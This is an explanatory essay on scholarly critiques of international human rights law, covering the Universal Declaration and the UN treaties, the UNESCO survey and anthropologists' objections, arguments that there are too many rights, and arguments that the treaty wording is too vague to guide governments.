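# Scholarly critiques of human rights law: too many rights, vague wording and a recent origin

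## The human rights instruments and the idea that they record a moral consensus

Human rights are standards that aim to protect people everywhere from severe abuse by governments, laws and societies. They include the rights to freedom from torture, a fair trial, freedom of religion and education. Since 1948 states have written long lists of such rights into declarations and treaties, which lawyers call human rights instruments. Judges, diplomats and campaigners often treat these instruments as the nearest thing humanity has to a written moral consensus. In *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, a 2008 note for the UN's legal library, Cançado Trindade credits the 1948 declaration with helping to make human rights "the common language of humankind". Several historians, lawyers and political scientists think such claims go much too far.

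### The Declaration and the treaties

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), a list of rights in 30 articles, in Paris on 10 December 1948. Articles 3 to 21 cover civil and political rights, including the rights to property and to asylum. Articles 22 to 28 cover economic, social and cultural rights, such as social security and education. Because the UDHR is a declaration and not a treaty, states took on no legal duty by voting for it. The text describes it as "a common standard of achievement", which presents it as a target.

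Parts of the Declaration have since become law. A United Nations fact sheet (2012) notes that the bans on torture and racial discrimination are now widely accepted as customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states have long treated them as binding. Some commentators would extend that status to the whole Declaration.

A treaty creates legal duties, but only for the states that join it. The drafters at first planned a single treaty that would turn the whole Declaration into law. After long discussion, the General Assembly asked for two. It adopted both in December 1966, and they came into force in 1976. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) covers matters such as fair trial, free expression and elections. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) covers work, health, education and an adequate standard of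 living. Its article 2 requires less of states in the short run. Each must take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", towards the full realisation of the rights. Under this principle, which lawyers call progressive realisation, a poor state must start at once but may take a long time to finish.

The list of rights changed between the Declaration and the two Covenants. The ICCPR added rights for detainees and minorities, and neither treaty included the right to property, which the General Assembly had endorsed in 1948. These changes are a small reason not to treat the instruments as restatements of one agreed text.

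The UN counts nine core human rights treaties, including the two Covenants. Most of the later ones address a particular group or abuse. The party numbers below come from the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) and can include a few parties that are not UN members.

| Treaty | Adopted | Parties at 30 April 2026 |
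|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 1965 | 182 |
| Economic, social and cultural rights (ICESCR) | 1966 | 173 |
| Civil and political rights (ICCPR) | 1966 | 175 |
| Discrimination against women | 1979 | 189 |
| Torture | 1984 | 176 |
| Rights of the child | 1989 | 196 |
| Migrant workers | 1990 | not on the UN's list |
| Persons with disabilities | 2006 | 193 |
| Enforced disappearance | 2006 | not on the UN's list |

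A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which signals that it intends to join and obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It then ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal document with the UN Secretary-General, and is bound by it. A state that never signed can accede instead, with the same effect as ratifying. When it joins, a state may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters a provision in its own case, as long as the reservation does not contradict the treaty's object and purpose. Two parties to the same treaty may therefore have accepted rather different duties, so the totals in the table somewhat overstate how much their governments have agreed on.

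Each core treaty has a committee that monitors it. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, each committee has 10 to 25 independent experts elected by states. A state must report to the committee, usually every four or five years, on what it has done to apply the treaty. The experts question its delegation and then publish "concluding observations" with recommendations. They also write general comments, which interpret the treaty's wording, and most committees can hear complaints from individuals if the state concerned has accepted that procedure. Many reports arrive late or never, and in 2012 some committees were two years behind in reviewing those they had received. The committees are also short of money, and a 2026 submission by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) and other groups describes visits that the committees had cancelled or postponed indefinitely.

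### Three things called "human rights"

People use "human rights" to mean more than the instruments. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, distinguish a set of moral claims, a legal regime, and a cultural practice and social movement. For example, the moral right not to be tortured holds whether or not any law forbids torture. The legal right exists because states enacted it, in article 7 of the ICCPR and later in the 1984 Convention against Torture. The movement consists of people who document torture, lobby against it and teach prisoners' families what they can demand.

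Evidence about the human rights movement, human rights law or the moral idea behind them does not carry over to the others. A movement can be young while the moral idea behind it is old, and a badly drafted law can rest on a clear moral claim. Alston (2024), in *International Human Rights*, complains that sweeping assessments of the past two decades have too often judged human rights "tout court", without saying which of the many things called human rights they had examined. Not everyone accepts that the legal rights rest on moral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* points out that a person can, without contradiction, believe that human rights exist only where states have made them law.

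### How much agreement there was in 1948

The drafting began in the UN Commission on Human Rights, which had 18 member states. Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States chaired it, and René Cassin of France, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Peng Chun Chang of China were among the leading figures. Malay Mail (2023) reports that Hansa Mehta, an Indian advocate of women's rights, is widely credited with changing "All men" to "All human beings" in the first article. The General Assembly's Third Committee then spent 81 meetings on the draft and received 168 formal proposals for amendments, according to Cançado Trindade's note and its annexed history. The committee approved the result by 29 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

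In the full Assembly, 48 states voted in favour, none voted against and 8 abstained, while Honduras and Yemen did not vote. The roll call attached to the United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) lists the abstainers as the Soviet Union, the Byelorussian and Ukrainian Soviet republics, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Six of the eight had communist governments. One interpretation, given in Wikipedia's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, is that South Africa abstained to protect apartheid.

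Western governments could not have carried the Declaration on their own. Of the 48 votes in favour, 19 came from Latin America and the Caribbean, 14 from Europe, North America and Australasia, 12 from Asia (counting Turkey) and 3 from Africa.

Much of the world was also missing from the roll call. Only four of the UN's 58 members were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Most of Africa and large parts of Asia and the Caribbean were under colonial rule, and the people who lived there had no vote. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which governed many of these people, all voted in favour. Germany, Italy and Japan were not yet members. The text also had no legal force, so voting for it committed a government to very little, which frustrated the British delegates at the time.

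The two Covenants, as Prabhakaran and colleagues observe, drew on a larger group of countries after decolonisation, and former colonies now make up a large share of the treaties' parties. The 196 parties to the child rights convention are better evidence of broad official agreement than the 48 votes for the Universal Declaration in 1948. But this is still agreement among governments, which have joined treaties for many reasons besides conviction.

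### The UNESCO inquiry and Maritain's remark

In 1947, while the Commission was still drafting, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, looked beyond governments and asked thinkers around the world what philosophical principles a declaration of rights could rest on. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes the survey in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In March and April UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires, each with a short history of earlier declarations and a list of rights to comment on. About 60 replies came back. A committee of experts under the British historian E. H. Carr met in Paris in late June to assess them and sent its conclusions to the Commission in August.

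Most of the Commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey, and they reacted with confusion and some anger when they took up the report at a closed session in Geneva that December. The Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to circulate the report to member states or use it in the drafting.

UNESCO published 30 of the replies as a book in 1949. The book drew new attention half a century later, when Mary Ann Glendon used it in *A World Made New*, her 2001 history of the Declaration. Others later cited the survey as proof that the principles of human rights are present in all the world's cultures. Goodale calls that conclusion implausible in *Letters to the Contrary*, an edition of the survey papers that adds 22 replies from the archives.

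The replies support Goodale. Some respondents did write about rights from within Confucian or Hindu thought, and the Indian poet Humayun Kabir declared that the age of separate civilisations, each with its own conception of rights, was gone for good. Others rejected the premise. The British critic Herbert Read thought the very words "cannot be interchanged internationally without ambiguity and misunderstanding". The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce held that criticism had destroyed the theory of natural rights on which such declarations depend. Morris Ernst, who had co-founded the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to answer formally because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. There was no consensus among the sixty or so intellectuals UNESCO had picked, who could not have spoken for the world's cultures in any case.

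Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who wrote the introduction to the 1949 book, made the best-known remark from this episode. Asked how people of such different outlooks could agree on a list of rights, he answered, in V. Bradley Lewis's version, that they could agree "provided no one asks us why". Maritain was not among the main drafters, and Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes his formal part in the process as brief. But his remark is a fair account of how a Thomist, a liberal and a Confucian might all endorse the same document.

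Agreement on a list of rights, without agreement on the reasons for them, can settle only some questions. It is enough where the list names a practice outright, as with slavery. But when two rights conflict, or somebody has to decide whether an old right covers a new practice, people usually go back to the reasons for having the right, and the signatories have no shared reasons to consult.

### The anthropologists' objection

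The sharpest doubts of the period came from anthropology. In June 1947 Melville Herskovits, an American anthropologist who had also written for the UNESCO survey, finished the text that became the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). It was addressed to the Commission in the name of the association's executive board, although the association now says Herskovits wrote it in a personal capacity. He asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without merely restating the values of Western Europe and America.

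Herskovits's argument rests on three principles. First, people develop their personalities only through the culture they grow up in, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. Second, science has found no way to rank cultures by quality, which in his view validates that respect. Third, standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so to the extent that a declaration grows out of one culture's beliefs, it is less applicable to mankind as a whole. His argument draws on the history of colonial rule, in which Europeans and Americans had justified conquest and exploitation by the supposed inferiority of other ways of life. He doubted that a new document in the same spirit would convince an Indonesian or an African, and he wanted the declaration to include a right of people to live by their own traditions.

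Herskovits's reasoning has a gap, because the fact that nobody can rank cultures scientifically does not show that anyone owes them respect. The duty of respect is itself a moral principle, and he applied it to everyone, which seems inconsistent if all values are local. His view of freedom raised a related problem. If people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom, then someone whose own society oppresses them seems to have no ground for complaint. Herskovits saw this and replied that a people could call on its underlying cultural values to restrain its government. This works only if every culture contains suitable values, and here he was more of a universalist than his reputation suggests. He wrote of a "hard core of similarities between cultures" that colonisers had overlooked, and he took the worldwide acclaim for the Atlantic Charter, the Allied statement of aims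 from 1941, as evidence that very different peoples understand freedom and seek it.

The statement is therefore a weaker objection to the idea that some values are shared than to the idea that a text drafted in 1948, with most colonised peoples absent, must have captured them. Anthropologists later changed their minds about human rights. Members of the American Anthropological Association adopted its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which commits the profession to protecting human rights. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) goes further and calls the rights inherent in human existence, but it still describes earlier attempts to write them down as "culture-bound".

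### The consensus claim and its critics

People who call the human rights instruments a moral consensus are claiming that the norms are widely shared, clear enough to apply, and long-standing. A norm can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Almost everyone might endorse a right to health, for instance, without knowing what it requires of a hospital with too few beds. AI guidelines have also relied on this claim of consensus, and Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend human rights to AI researchers as values with cross-cultural recognition.

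The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on human rights, though sympathetic to them, finds no worldwide moral unanimity about them, while granting that acceptance has grown in recent decades. It adds that declarations and treaties are intended to change existing norms, not just to describe a consensus. On this view, a gap between the text and what people believe is a problem for readers who cite the text as a record of what humanity already thinks, but not for the drafters.

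Four lines of criticism press on the claim in different places:

- **The lists are too long.** Each newly recognised right, on this argument, lowers the force of the others. The target is mainly the assertion that the norms are widely shared, since agreement on a short core need not stretch to everything that states have added to it.
- **The wording is too vague.** The law professor Eric Posner, in *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014), is the best-known critic to argue that the rights as written cannot tell a government what to do. If so, they are not clear enough to apply.
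- **The movement is in decline.** Stephen Hopgood, a scholar of international relations, announced its "endtimes" in a book of 2013. This again concerns how widely people share the norms, but as a question about the present and the future: a consensus that existed in the 1990s may be breaking up.
- **The history is short.** The historian Samuel Moyn holds that a genuine social movement around human rights appeared only in the 1970s, which would make the norms much less long-standing than the date 1948 suggests.

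## Are there too many human rights?

Critics who say there are too many human rights usually argue that the list has become very long and that its length weakens every right on it. The first claim should be easier to prove, and several critics have tried to do so by counting the rights.

### What the counts include

In *What's Right with Human Rights*, a review of Posner's 2014 book, Beth Simmons, a professor of international affairs at Harvard, quotes his count of 20 human rights in 1975, 100 in 1980, 175 in 1990 and 300 at the time of writing. In *The twilight of human rights law*, an openDemocracy essay from about the same time, Posner put the total at "as many as 400", from about a dozen treaties, but did not explain the extra hundred.

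According to Simmons, the appendix to Posner's book lists every statement of a right in every treaty, including repetitions. Each requirement of a fair trial has its own entry. Freedom from torture and the right to complain about torture count as two rights, and principles of non-discrimination count three times because several treaties repeat them. Reason's *Paper Rights*, a friendlier review, gives the right to an interpreter in official proceedings as one of the 300 rights. Posner rightly tells his readers not to take the number literally, but this leaves it of little use.

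Michael O'Flaherty, who spent eight years on the committee that monitors the ICCPR, replied to Posner in openDemocracy's *Human rights law makes a difference*. He could not see how Posner had counted 400 rights. He argued that most of the rights in the treaties on women, children or torture are the core rights of the two Covenants applied to a particular setting. But he conceded that there are probably too many instruments, some of them badly drafted.

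Posner's figure of 20 rights for 1975 makes sense only if he counted treaties from the year they came into force, because the two Covenants of 1966 list far more rights than that and came into force in 1976. Most of the jump from 20 to 100 therefore probably comes from the Covenants taking effect, and much of their content had been in the Universal Declaration since 1948. States did take on new legal duties in those years, but the list of things that people called human rights grew much less than the series suggests.

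The largest total comes from Jacob Mchangama and Guglielmo Verdirame, co-founders of a research group called the Freedom Rights Project. In *The danger of human rights proliferation* (2013), they counted 64 human rights agreements under the UN and the Council of Europe. A country that belonged to both bodies and had ratified every agreement would have to comply with 1,377 provisions. This is a count of clauses, and they allow that some may be technical. The total could apply only to a European state, because only European states belong to the Council of Europe. O'Flaherty points out that few states ratify every treaty, and those that ratify usually enter reservations.

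A fair count would first need a definition of a single right. Theilen (2021) observes in *The inflation of human rights* that the number of rights depends on how generally one phrases them, so a fair trial can be one right or a dozen. The count would then have to merge repeated provisions, exclude technical clauses, separate worldwide from regional texts, and include only what a given state has accepted. None of the totals above meets these conditions. A count that did would still show some growth, because the later treaties contain duties, such as accommodation for disabled people, that the Covenants do not state explicitly.

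A count of rights would also leave out growth through interpretation. A court can decide whether night flights over a suburb are lawful by applying the right to respect for private life, without ever mentioning a right to sleep. Existing rights then cover more of life without any new ones being added to the list. Theilen therefore thinks that critics of proliferation have to worry about interpretation as well as new rights, and this seems correct. It also means that even a careful count cannot settle whether human rights law has grown too large.

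### A complaint as old as the Declaration

In 1967 the British political philosopher Maurice Cranston gave the classic statement of the worry that there are too many human rights. He warned, in a passage quoted by Theilen, that a declaration overloaded with false human rights would push all talk of human rights into "the twilight world of utopian aspiration". He argued that a genuine human right had to be universal, practicable and of paramount importance, and he wanted to exclude welfare rights. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made much the same complaint in 1966. Welfare rights had been in the Universal Declaration from the beginning, so these early critics were objecting to the original list, before most of the growth that later writers complain about.

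Richard Bilder, an American international lawyer, concluded in 1969 that a claim is in practice an international human right if the UN General Assembly says it is. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights "inflation"*, he also feared that the proliferation of rights would distort the usefulness of human rights "as an ordering concept". A list of rights can help a government set priorities only if many claims are left off it.

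Fifteen years later Philip Alston thought the Assembly was wasting the authority Bilder had described. His *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984) collected proposals for rights to tourism, sleep, disarmament and coexistence with nature. UN bodies had already recognised others in some form, including rights to development, peace and a clean environment. One of his examples was a draft declaration on youth, sent to the Assembly by six governments in 1982, which included a right "to fight illiteracy" and a right to take a suitable part in modernising teaching. Alston expected that nobody would refer the draft to the UN's Commission on Human Rights for comment. He suggested that states become more blasé about what a vote in favour means the more often they vote on new rights.

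Alston proposed "quality control" through procedure instead of trying to improve on Cranston's three tests. Philosophers could argue about such criteria indefinitely, he wrote, and a political body like the UN would never apply them objectively enough. He hoped that a more careful process would indirectly keep out many of the proposals that such criteria would exclude.

Two years later the Assembly adopted guidelines of its own. The UN General Assembly's *Setting international standards in the field of human rights* (1986) invites states to check that a new instrument:

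- is consistent with existing human rights law;
- has a fundamental character and derives from human dignity;
- is precise enough to create identifiable and practicable rights and obligations;
- provides realistic machinery for implementation, where appropriate;
- attracts broad international support.

The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The tests are sensible, but the resolution only invites states to bear them in mind, and the governments that would apply them also propose the new rights.

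Some evidence suggests that the Assembly has been strict all the same. Jimoh, in *The Status of "New Rights" Before the African Human Rights Commission* (2024), reports that more than fifty proposed rights have yet to be recognised. The Assembly recognised only two in about twelve years: the right to water and sanitation in 2010, and the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022. This total also depends on definitions, since OpenGlobalRights counts a right to peace and a declaration on the rights of peasants among the UN's recent endorsements. Still, a handful of additions in a decade is far from the explosion that Mchangama and Verdirame describe.

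The American lawyer Hurst Hannum, among the best-known recent critics, thinks human rights are close to being undermined by their own success, and that many advocates confuse their social agendas with internationally recognised rights. In *Rescuing Human Rights* (2019), he also suspects some governments of bad faith. The philosopher John Tasioulas summarises this charge in *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law* (2019) as the claim that governments hostile or indifferent to human rights often promote new ones to "drown" the whole project.

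Mchangama and Verdirame make a similar accusation and support it with voting figures. In June 2013 the UN Human Rights Council passed a Cuban-sponsored resolution on "human rights and international solidarity" by 32 votes to 15. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed ten of the 32 supporters as free, 15 as partly free and seven as not free. It classed all but one of the 15 opponents as free. These figures fit the idea that authoritarian governments use vague new rights as cover, but they fit a dispute over money about as well. The resolution aimed in part to make development aid a human right for states, and its opponents were European countries, the United States, Japan and South Korea, which would have had to pay. The vote is therefore weak evidence about either side's sincerity.

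### The inflation objection and the right to a clean environment

The inflation objection is that states keep recognising more human rights, but the attention, money and outrage that people can devote to violations do not grow as fast. Each right therefore gets a smaller share, and a government that violates one has less to fear. A commentator whom Marks (2016) quotes complains of "a surplus of human rights", all of them supposedly equal in importance, and Mchangama and Verdirame compare human rights to a currency in free fall.

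The comparison with money is weaker than it looks. Printing banknotes lowers the value of the old ones because the notes are interchangeable. Rights are not interchangeable, and most people can tell that torture is more serious than a lack of holidays. The objection holds only if minor or doubtful rights change how people treat the major ones, and the comparison does not explain how that happens.

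The right to a clean environment is a good test case. The General Assembly recognised the right in July 2022 by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Human Rights Council had done so the year before, with the support of more than 1,300 civil society organisations and 15 UN agencies. As Jimoh explains, Assembly resolutions are generally not binding. This one also does not declare that the right has become customary law.

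The vote may not have added anything to the list. Alston had found UN bodies endorsing a right to a clean environment in 1984, and according to the preamble to the 2022 resolution, a vast majority of states had already recognised it in some form. In 2018 the committee that monitors the ICCPR had also included environmental degradation among the conditions that a state should address to protect the right to life.

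Defenders of new rights generalize from cases like this. Truly new rights are rare, according to OpenGlobalRights, and most supposed additions apply old rights to new situations or to groups that earlier interpreters neglected. For instance, the drafters of the treaties deliberately left the lists of prohibited grounds of discrimination open so that later readers could include people such as gay men and lesbians. Theilen mostly agrees, since people who argue for a right to water start from existing rights to life, health and an adequate standard of living. But Theilen also rejects the idea that judges simply discover what a right always meant, because somebody has to decide how far it reaches.

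If, as this argument holds, the right to a clean environment only restates what the rights to life and health already required, the 2022 vote to recognize it cannot have diluted those rights, but it cannot have achieved much either. Supporters of the new right campaigned for decades because they expected recognition to change what governments must do. The list of rights therefore probably did grow, although the new right partly overlaps with existing ones.

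The claim that attention is limited is most plausible for the UN's monitoring committees. They are short of money and behind with their work, and each new treaty committee competes for the same funds. A non-binding resolution does not by itself create a committee. Outside the UN, attention seems much less limited. The women's organisations that demanded recognition at the 1993 Vienna conference, under the slogan "women's rights are human rights", brought their own members and energy. The 1,300 organisations behind the environmental right may have done the same, although some of them could have spent that effort on older causes.

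Different rights can also share costs. Simmons points out that a state which pays for courts to hold fair trials under the ICCPR has also paid for much of what it needs to protect women under a different treaty. Once a school bus is running, letting girls ride on it costs little more. Some rights, such as health care and housing, are expensive, but she argues that adding up rights as if each had to be paid for separately ignores how much they share.

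There is least evidence for the last step, in which the older rights lose their force. Mchangama and Verdirame note that by 2013 Freedom House had recorded seven consecutive years of decline in basic civil and political rights. But the list of rights had been growing for decades before that, and according to Simmons, Posner's own book shows Freedom House's measure of freedom improving over the longer run. Critics who blame proliferation for the decline need to explain why it did not prevent the earlier improvement.

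*International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the expansion of human rights law also changed international law in deeper ways that have harmed it as a whole, for instance by bringing in as "law" many norms that states routinely violate. This objection is more about what counts as law than about the number of rights, so shortening the list would not obviously help. Even a short list would include freedom from torture, which many states have promised to respect but still violate.

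Showing dilution directly would require evidence that governments or the public took torture less seriously after they recognised other rights. OpenGlobalRights is correct that the alleged harms "remain unproved", but they may still exist, since a gradual loss of seriousness would be hard to detect and we cannot observe how the last fifty years would have gone with fewer recognised rights. Posner worries more specifically that a government with enough rights to choose from can excuse its neglect of one by pointing to another, a problem he calls rights hypertrophy. That depends on how much room the treaties leave for such excuses, as well as on how many rights there are.

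The age of a right is a rather poor guide to how many governments will vote for it. The votes therefore do not support the concern that states agree on a short core of rights and that each addition harms this consensus. The environmental right received as many abstentions in 2022 as the Universal Declaration had in 1948, and more than three times the votes in favour. The solidarity resolution of 2013, by contrast, split the Human Rights Council about two to one. Alston's suspicion about blasé diplomats applies to all of these votes.

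### Which rights to remove

Even if there are too many human rights, Theilen argues, the inflation objection does not help decide which ones to remove. The worry that too many rights will devalue the real ones presupposes a way to recognise the real ones, which has to come from elsewhere. Theilen calls this gap the "formal emptiness" of the objection. Cranston used his three tests to fill it, and the writer Michael Ignatieff would keep what is "strictly necessary to the enjoyment of any life whatsoever". Alston relied on procedure, but that still requires a non-procedural reason for giving the General Assembly the last word over a regional court or a treaty committee.

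Theilen argues that people fill the gap with their politics. Cranston and Hayek aimed at welfare rights, Ignatieff's defensible core consists of civil and political rights, and Hannum doubts that anyone can rationally debate poverty in terms of rights. The objection thus protects the rights that suit a market economy and casts suspicion on claims that would change it. OpenGlobalRights gives a more openly political example, the Commission on Unalienable Rights, which US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo set up in 2019. It regards the commission as an attempt to focus attention on a narrow set of civil and political rights. Theilen would prefer curiosity about strange-sounding claims. At a workshop where a right of access to law was proposed, someone asked whether it would oblige the state to run buses so that villagers could reach a lawyer. The questioner meant this as a reason to reject the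 right, but Theilen thinks the buses are worth discussing.

The point about emptiness is sound, but it does not refute the objection, because a household can know that it is spending too much before it has decided what to cut. The political charge is only partly fair. Alston worried about proliferation as much as anyone, and he has long wanted economic and social rights to be as prominent as civil and political ones. His list of doubtful rights included disarmament and tourism, so it is hard to read as a defence of the free market. Theilen's criticism of the word "new" is stronger. Tasioulas mentions annual paid leave among the "novel" rights that ordinary people find hard to take seriously, but article 24 of the Universal Declaration has included a right to paid holidays since 1948.

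Tasioulas offers a criterion of the kind that Theilen finds missing. In his view, the purpose of international human rights law is to give effect to moral rights that all human beings have, so far as law is a suitable means of doing so. A moral right, unlike an interest, always comes with obligations that someone owes to its holder. Everyone has an interest in friendship, for example, but nobody has a duty to be everyone's friend. An interest supports a right only if it can justify an obligation that people are able to fulfil, that does not burden them excessively, and that is generally consistent with other rights. Tasioulas argues that inflation happens when lawyers overlook this difference between interests and rights. The number of rights does not matter much in itself, so a list of ten could be more inflated than a list of a hundred.

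Tasioulas's main example is the right to health. The committee that monitors the ICESCR describes it as closely related to other rights, including education, work and freedom from torture, and interpreters commonly treat it as including them. Torture does damage health, but if everything that affects health falls under the right to health, Tasioulas objects, that right would include most of the others and listing them separately would be pointless. The committee also lists demanding measures among the obligations that every state must meet immediately, including a national public health strategy based on epidemiological evidence, which commentators think even the richest countries would struggle to achieve. Tasioulas would confine the right to medical treatment, public health measures and certain social conditions that affect health, and would limit states' obligations under it to what they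 can reasonably owe.

This proposal is more discriminating than Cranston's because it does not single out welfare rights. Tasioulas keeps a right to health, and he criticises the ICCPR committee for similarly stretching the right to life to include living conditions such as housing. He thinks the distinction also answers Samuel Moyn, who complains that human rights have required too little of governments on inequality. On this view, human rights are only one part of morality, and a just society needs more than they can supply.

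The criterion works best when applied to specific environmental obligations rather than to the right as a whole. A state can usually stop a factory from poisoning a town's water without too great a burden, and it plausibly owes that to the residents. It cannot guarantee a stable climate on its own, and a "clean, healthy and sustainable" environment for everyone seems closer to an interest than to something a state has a duty to provide. A lawyer who followed Tasioulas would probably keep several specific obligations and drop the rest, rather than accept or reject the whole right that the Assembly voted for.

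Other people could apply the same criterion and reach different results, because it depends on which burdens they consider excessive. Alston's remark about philosophers who argue indefinitely applies here too. Tasioulas also allows the law to include rights that morality does not, where they would help people to respect moral rights, and this could restore many of the rights he removes. In the article he assumes his account of the law's purpose, which the prominent philosophers Martha Nussbaum, Charles Beitz and Allen Buchanan reject.

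This creates a problem for the claim that the instruments record a consensus. Deciding which rights are genuine requires a view about why people have rights, and Maritain thought that the supporters of the Universal Declaration could agree only as long as nobody asked them that question. States that accept the same list for different reasons are likely to disagree about which rights to remove.

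## Are the rights too vague to guide action?

People who accept the same list of rights can still disagree about what each right requires. A rule is indeterminate when it does not settle which of several incompatible actions someone should take. "Do not drive above 50 kilometres an hour" is clear to most drivers, while "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves most of the decision to the driver and perhaps later to a judge. Eric Posner and the Finnish international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi think that human rights treaties are mostly like the second rule. If they are right, the treaties give governments little guidance, no matter how many states have ratified them.

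### Where the texts leave the answer open

The simplest cause is open wording. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR, 1966) forbids "arbitrary" arrest and "degrading" treatment, and it entitles anyone held on a criminal charge to trial "within a reasonable time" or to release. The ICCPR doesn't specify how long that is, and a year in custody before trial may be reasonable in a complicated fraud case but outrageous over a stolen bicycle. The UN's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (ICESCR, 1966) similarly recognises a right to an "adequate" standard of living and to the "highest attainable standard" of health.

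Limitation clauses let a state restrict even a precisely worded right for listed purposes. Article 19 of the ICCPR grants everyone freedom of expression, but its third paragraph allows restrictions that are "provided by law" and "necessary" to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. A government that wants to close a newspaper can usually cite one of these purposes. In a passage that Simmons quotes, Posner judges the article "too vague to rule out significant constraints on expression", including many that Americans would clearly object to. The ICCPR has similar clauses for movement, religious practice, assembly and association. The ICESCR has a general clause, which permits limits that promote "the general welfare in a democratic society".

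Progressive realisation makes it hard to say when a state has broken the ICESCR. Article 2(1) ties the duty to a state's available resources, but a government can nearly always raise taxes, borrow more or cut military spending, so somebody has to decide how much of this money counts as available. An outsider who finds crowded hospitals cannot tell from the crowding alone whether the government has neglected its duty or done all it could.

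The treaties also lack a general rule for ranking rights when money is short. The ICESCR lists health in article 12 and education in article 13 but does not rank them. Koskenniemi's *Human Rights Mainstreaming as a Strategy for Institutional Power* quotes Samuli Seppänen, who studied the use of human rights in development policy and concluded that human rights law "does not recognize a rights hierarchy". This is slightly too strong, because article 4 of the ICCPR lets a state suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never the bans on torture and slavery. That gives those bans a kind of priority, but it does not help a finance minister choose between hospitals and schools.

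The philosopher James Griffin has a more basic complaint about the term "human right" itself. He calls it "nearly criterionless" because even philosophers and legal theorists have few agreed criteria for using it correctly. In a passage quoted by The Spectator, he asks for an account detailed enough to settle whether a proposed right is genuine and what it entitles people to. Griffin says he has no view about how many human rights there are, so he is not making the inflation objection. A lawyer might reply that legal rights need no philosophical criterion because the treaties list them. That settles which rights are genuine but not what they entitle people to, since someone can read "right to health" and still not know whether it covers only medical care or clean air as well.

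### Koskenniemi on rights that support both sides

Koskenniemi's essay is about "mainstreaming", the policy of requiring officials to consider human rights in all their routine decisions. He begins with why people want rights. Officials and experts usually decide by weighing advantages against disadvantages, and groups with little influence tend to lose. A right is supposed to put some things beyond that weighing. For example, the police may not torture a suspect, however useful the information might be.

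Almost anyone can phrase a demand as a right. A right that matters burdens someone else, who can usually describe freedom from that burden as a right too. Koskenniemi imagines protesters who enter a shop to campaign against genetically modified food. They invoke freedom of speech, and the owner invokes the right to property. City officials who have promised to respect human rights cannot tell from that promise whether to remove the protesters.

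Courts usually settle such conflicts by balancing. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe, considered the case of small French landowners who opposed hunting. The authorities had included their land in the territory of local hunting associations. The court asked whether France had struck a "fair balance" between the interests of the community and the owners' rights. Koskenniemi argues that judges cannot find such a balance by applying rights, because balancing decides how far the rights reach. Judges also need a view about policy, such as how much organised hunting matters. On his account, rights therefore depend on the official discretion they were meant to limit.

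Koskenniemi is more troubled by a case from Iraq. British forces had held a man with Iraqi and British citizenship for ten months, and he complained to the High Court in London that they had violated his human rights. The court replied in 2005 that the multinational force was there to restore the security on which the human rights of people in Iraq depended, and could detain people for that purpose. Koskenniemi concludes that if such a detention can be a human rights measure, anything can.

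That conclusion goes further than Koskenniemi's argument supports. The European Court ruled for the French landowners, and in 2011 it held that Britain had violated the detained man's right to liberty. Lawyers on both sides could cite rights, but their cases were not equally good. Koskenniemi can mostly accept this, since he concedes elsewhere in the essay that such questions have answers. His more careful claim is that people reach those answers by weighing security, money or administrative need, which they would have had to do anyway. Even if he is right about that, a right still has some effect if it changes which reasons a government has to give and who checks them.

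### Posner's step from vague rights to easy excuses

Koskenniemi writes mainly about how lawyers argue, but Posner connects the argument to what states do. In *Koskenniemi on human rights*, a short note on his own paper about Koskenniemi, Posner remarks that if Koskenniemi is right, it would be surprising if states obeyed human rights law.

Posner's *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* also offers an account of why the problem gets worse over time. In his essay for openDemocracy, he describes the original idea as a short list of the strongest human interests, which would justify foreign pressure on a government that disregarded them. But any short list omits things that many people value, and governments struggled to agree on what to include. Some cared most about political freedom, others about employment and health care. The easiest compromise is to include everyone's favourites, so the list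 grows. Protecting most of these rights costs money, and budgets are limited, so a longer list brings more trade-offs. Since the treaties do not rank the rights, a government can use any trade-off as an excuse for neglecting some of them. In Posner's account, this leads to rights hypertrophy, in which rights become so numerous that no single one constrains the government any longer.

This argument has some force, because a list of *n* rights contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict. Ten rights make 45 pairs, and thirty make 435. A government needs only one plausible conflict to have an excuse. But many pairs never conflict in practice. For instance, the ICCPR gives every child a right to a name, and it is hard to think of another right that a state would have to sacrifice for it.

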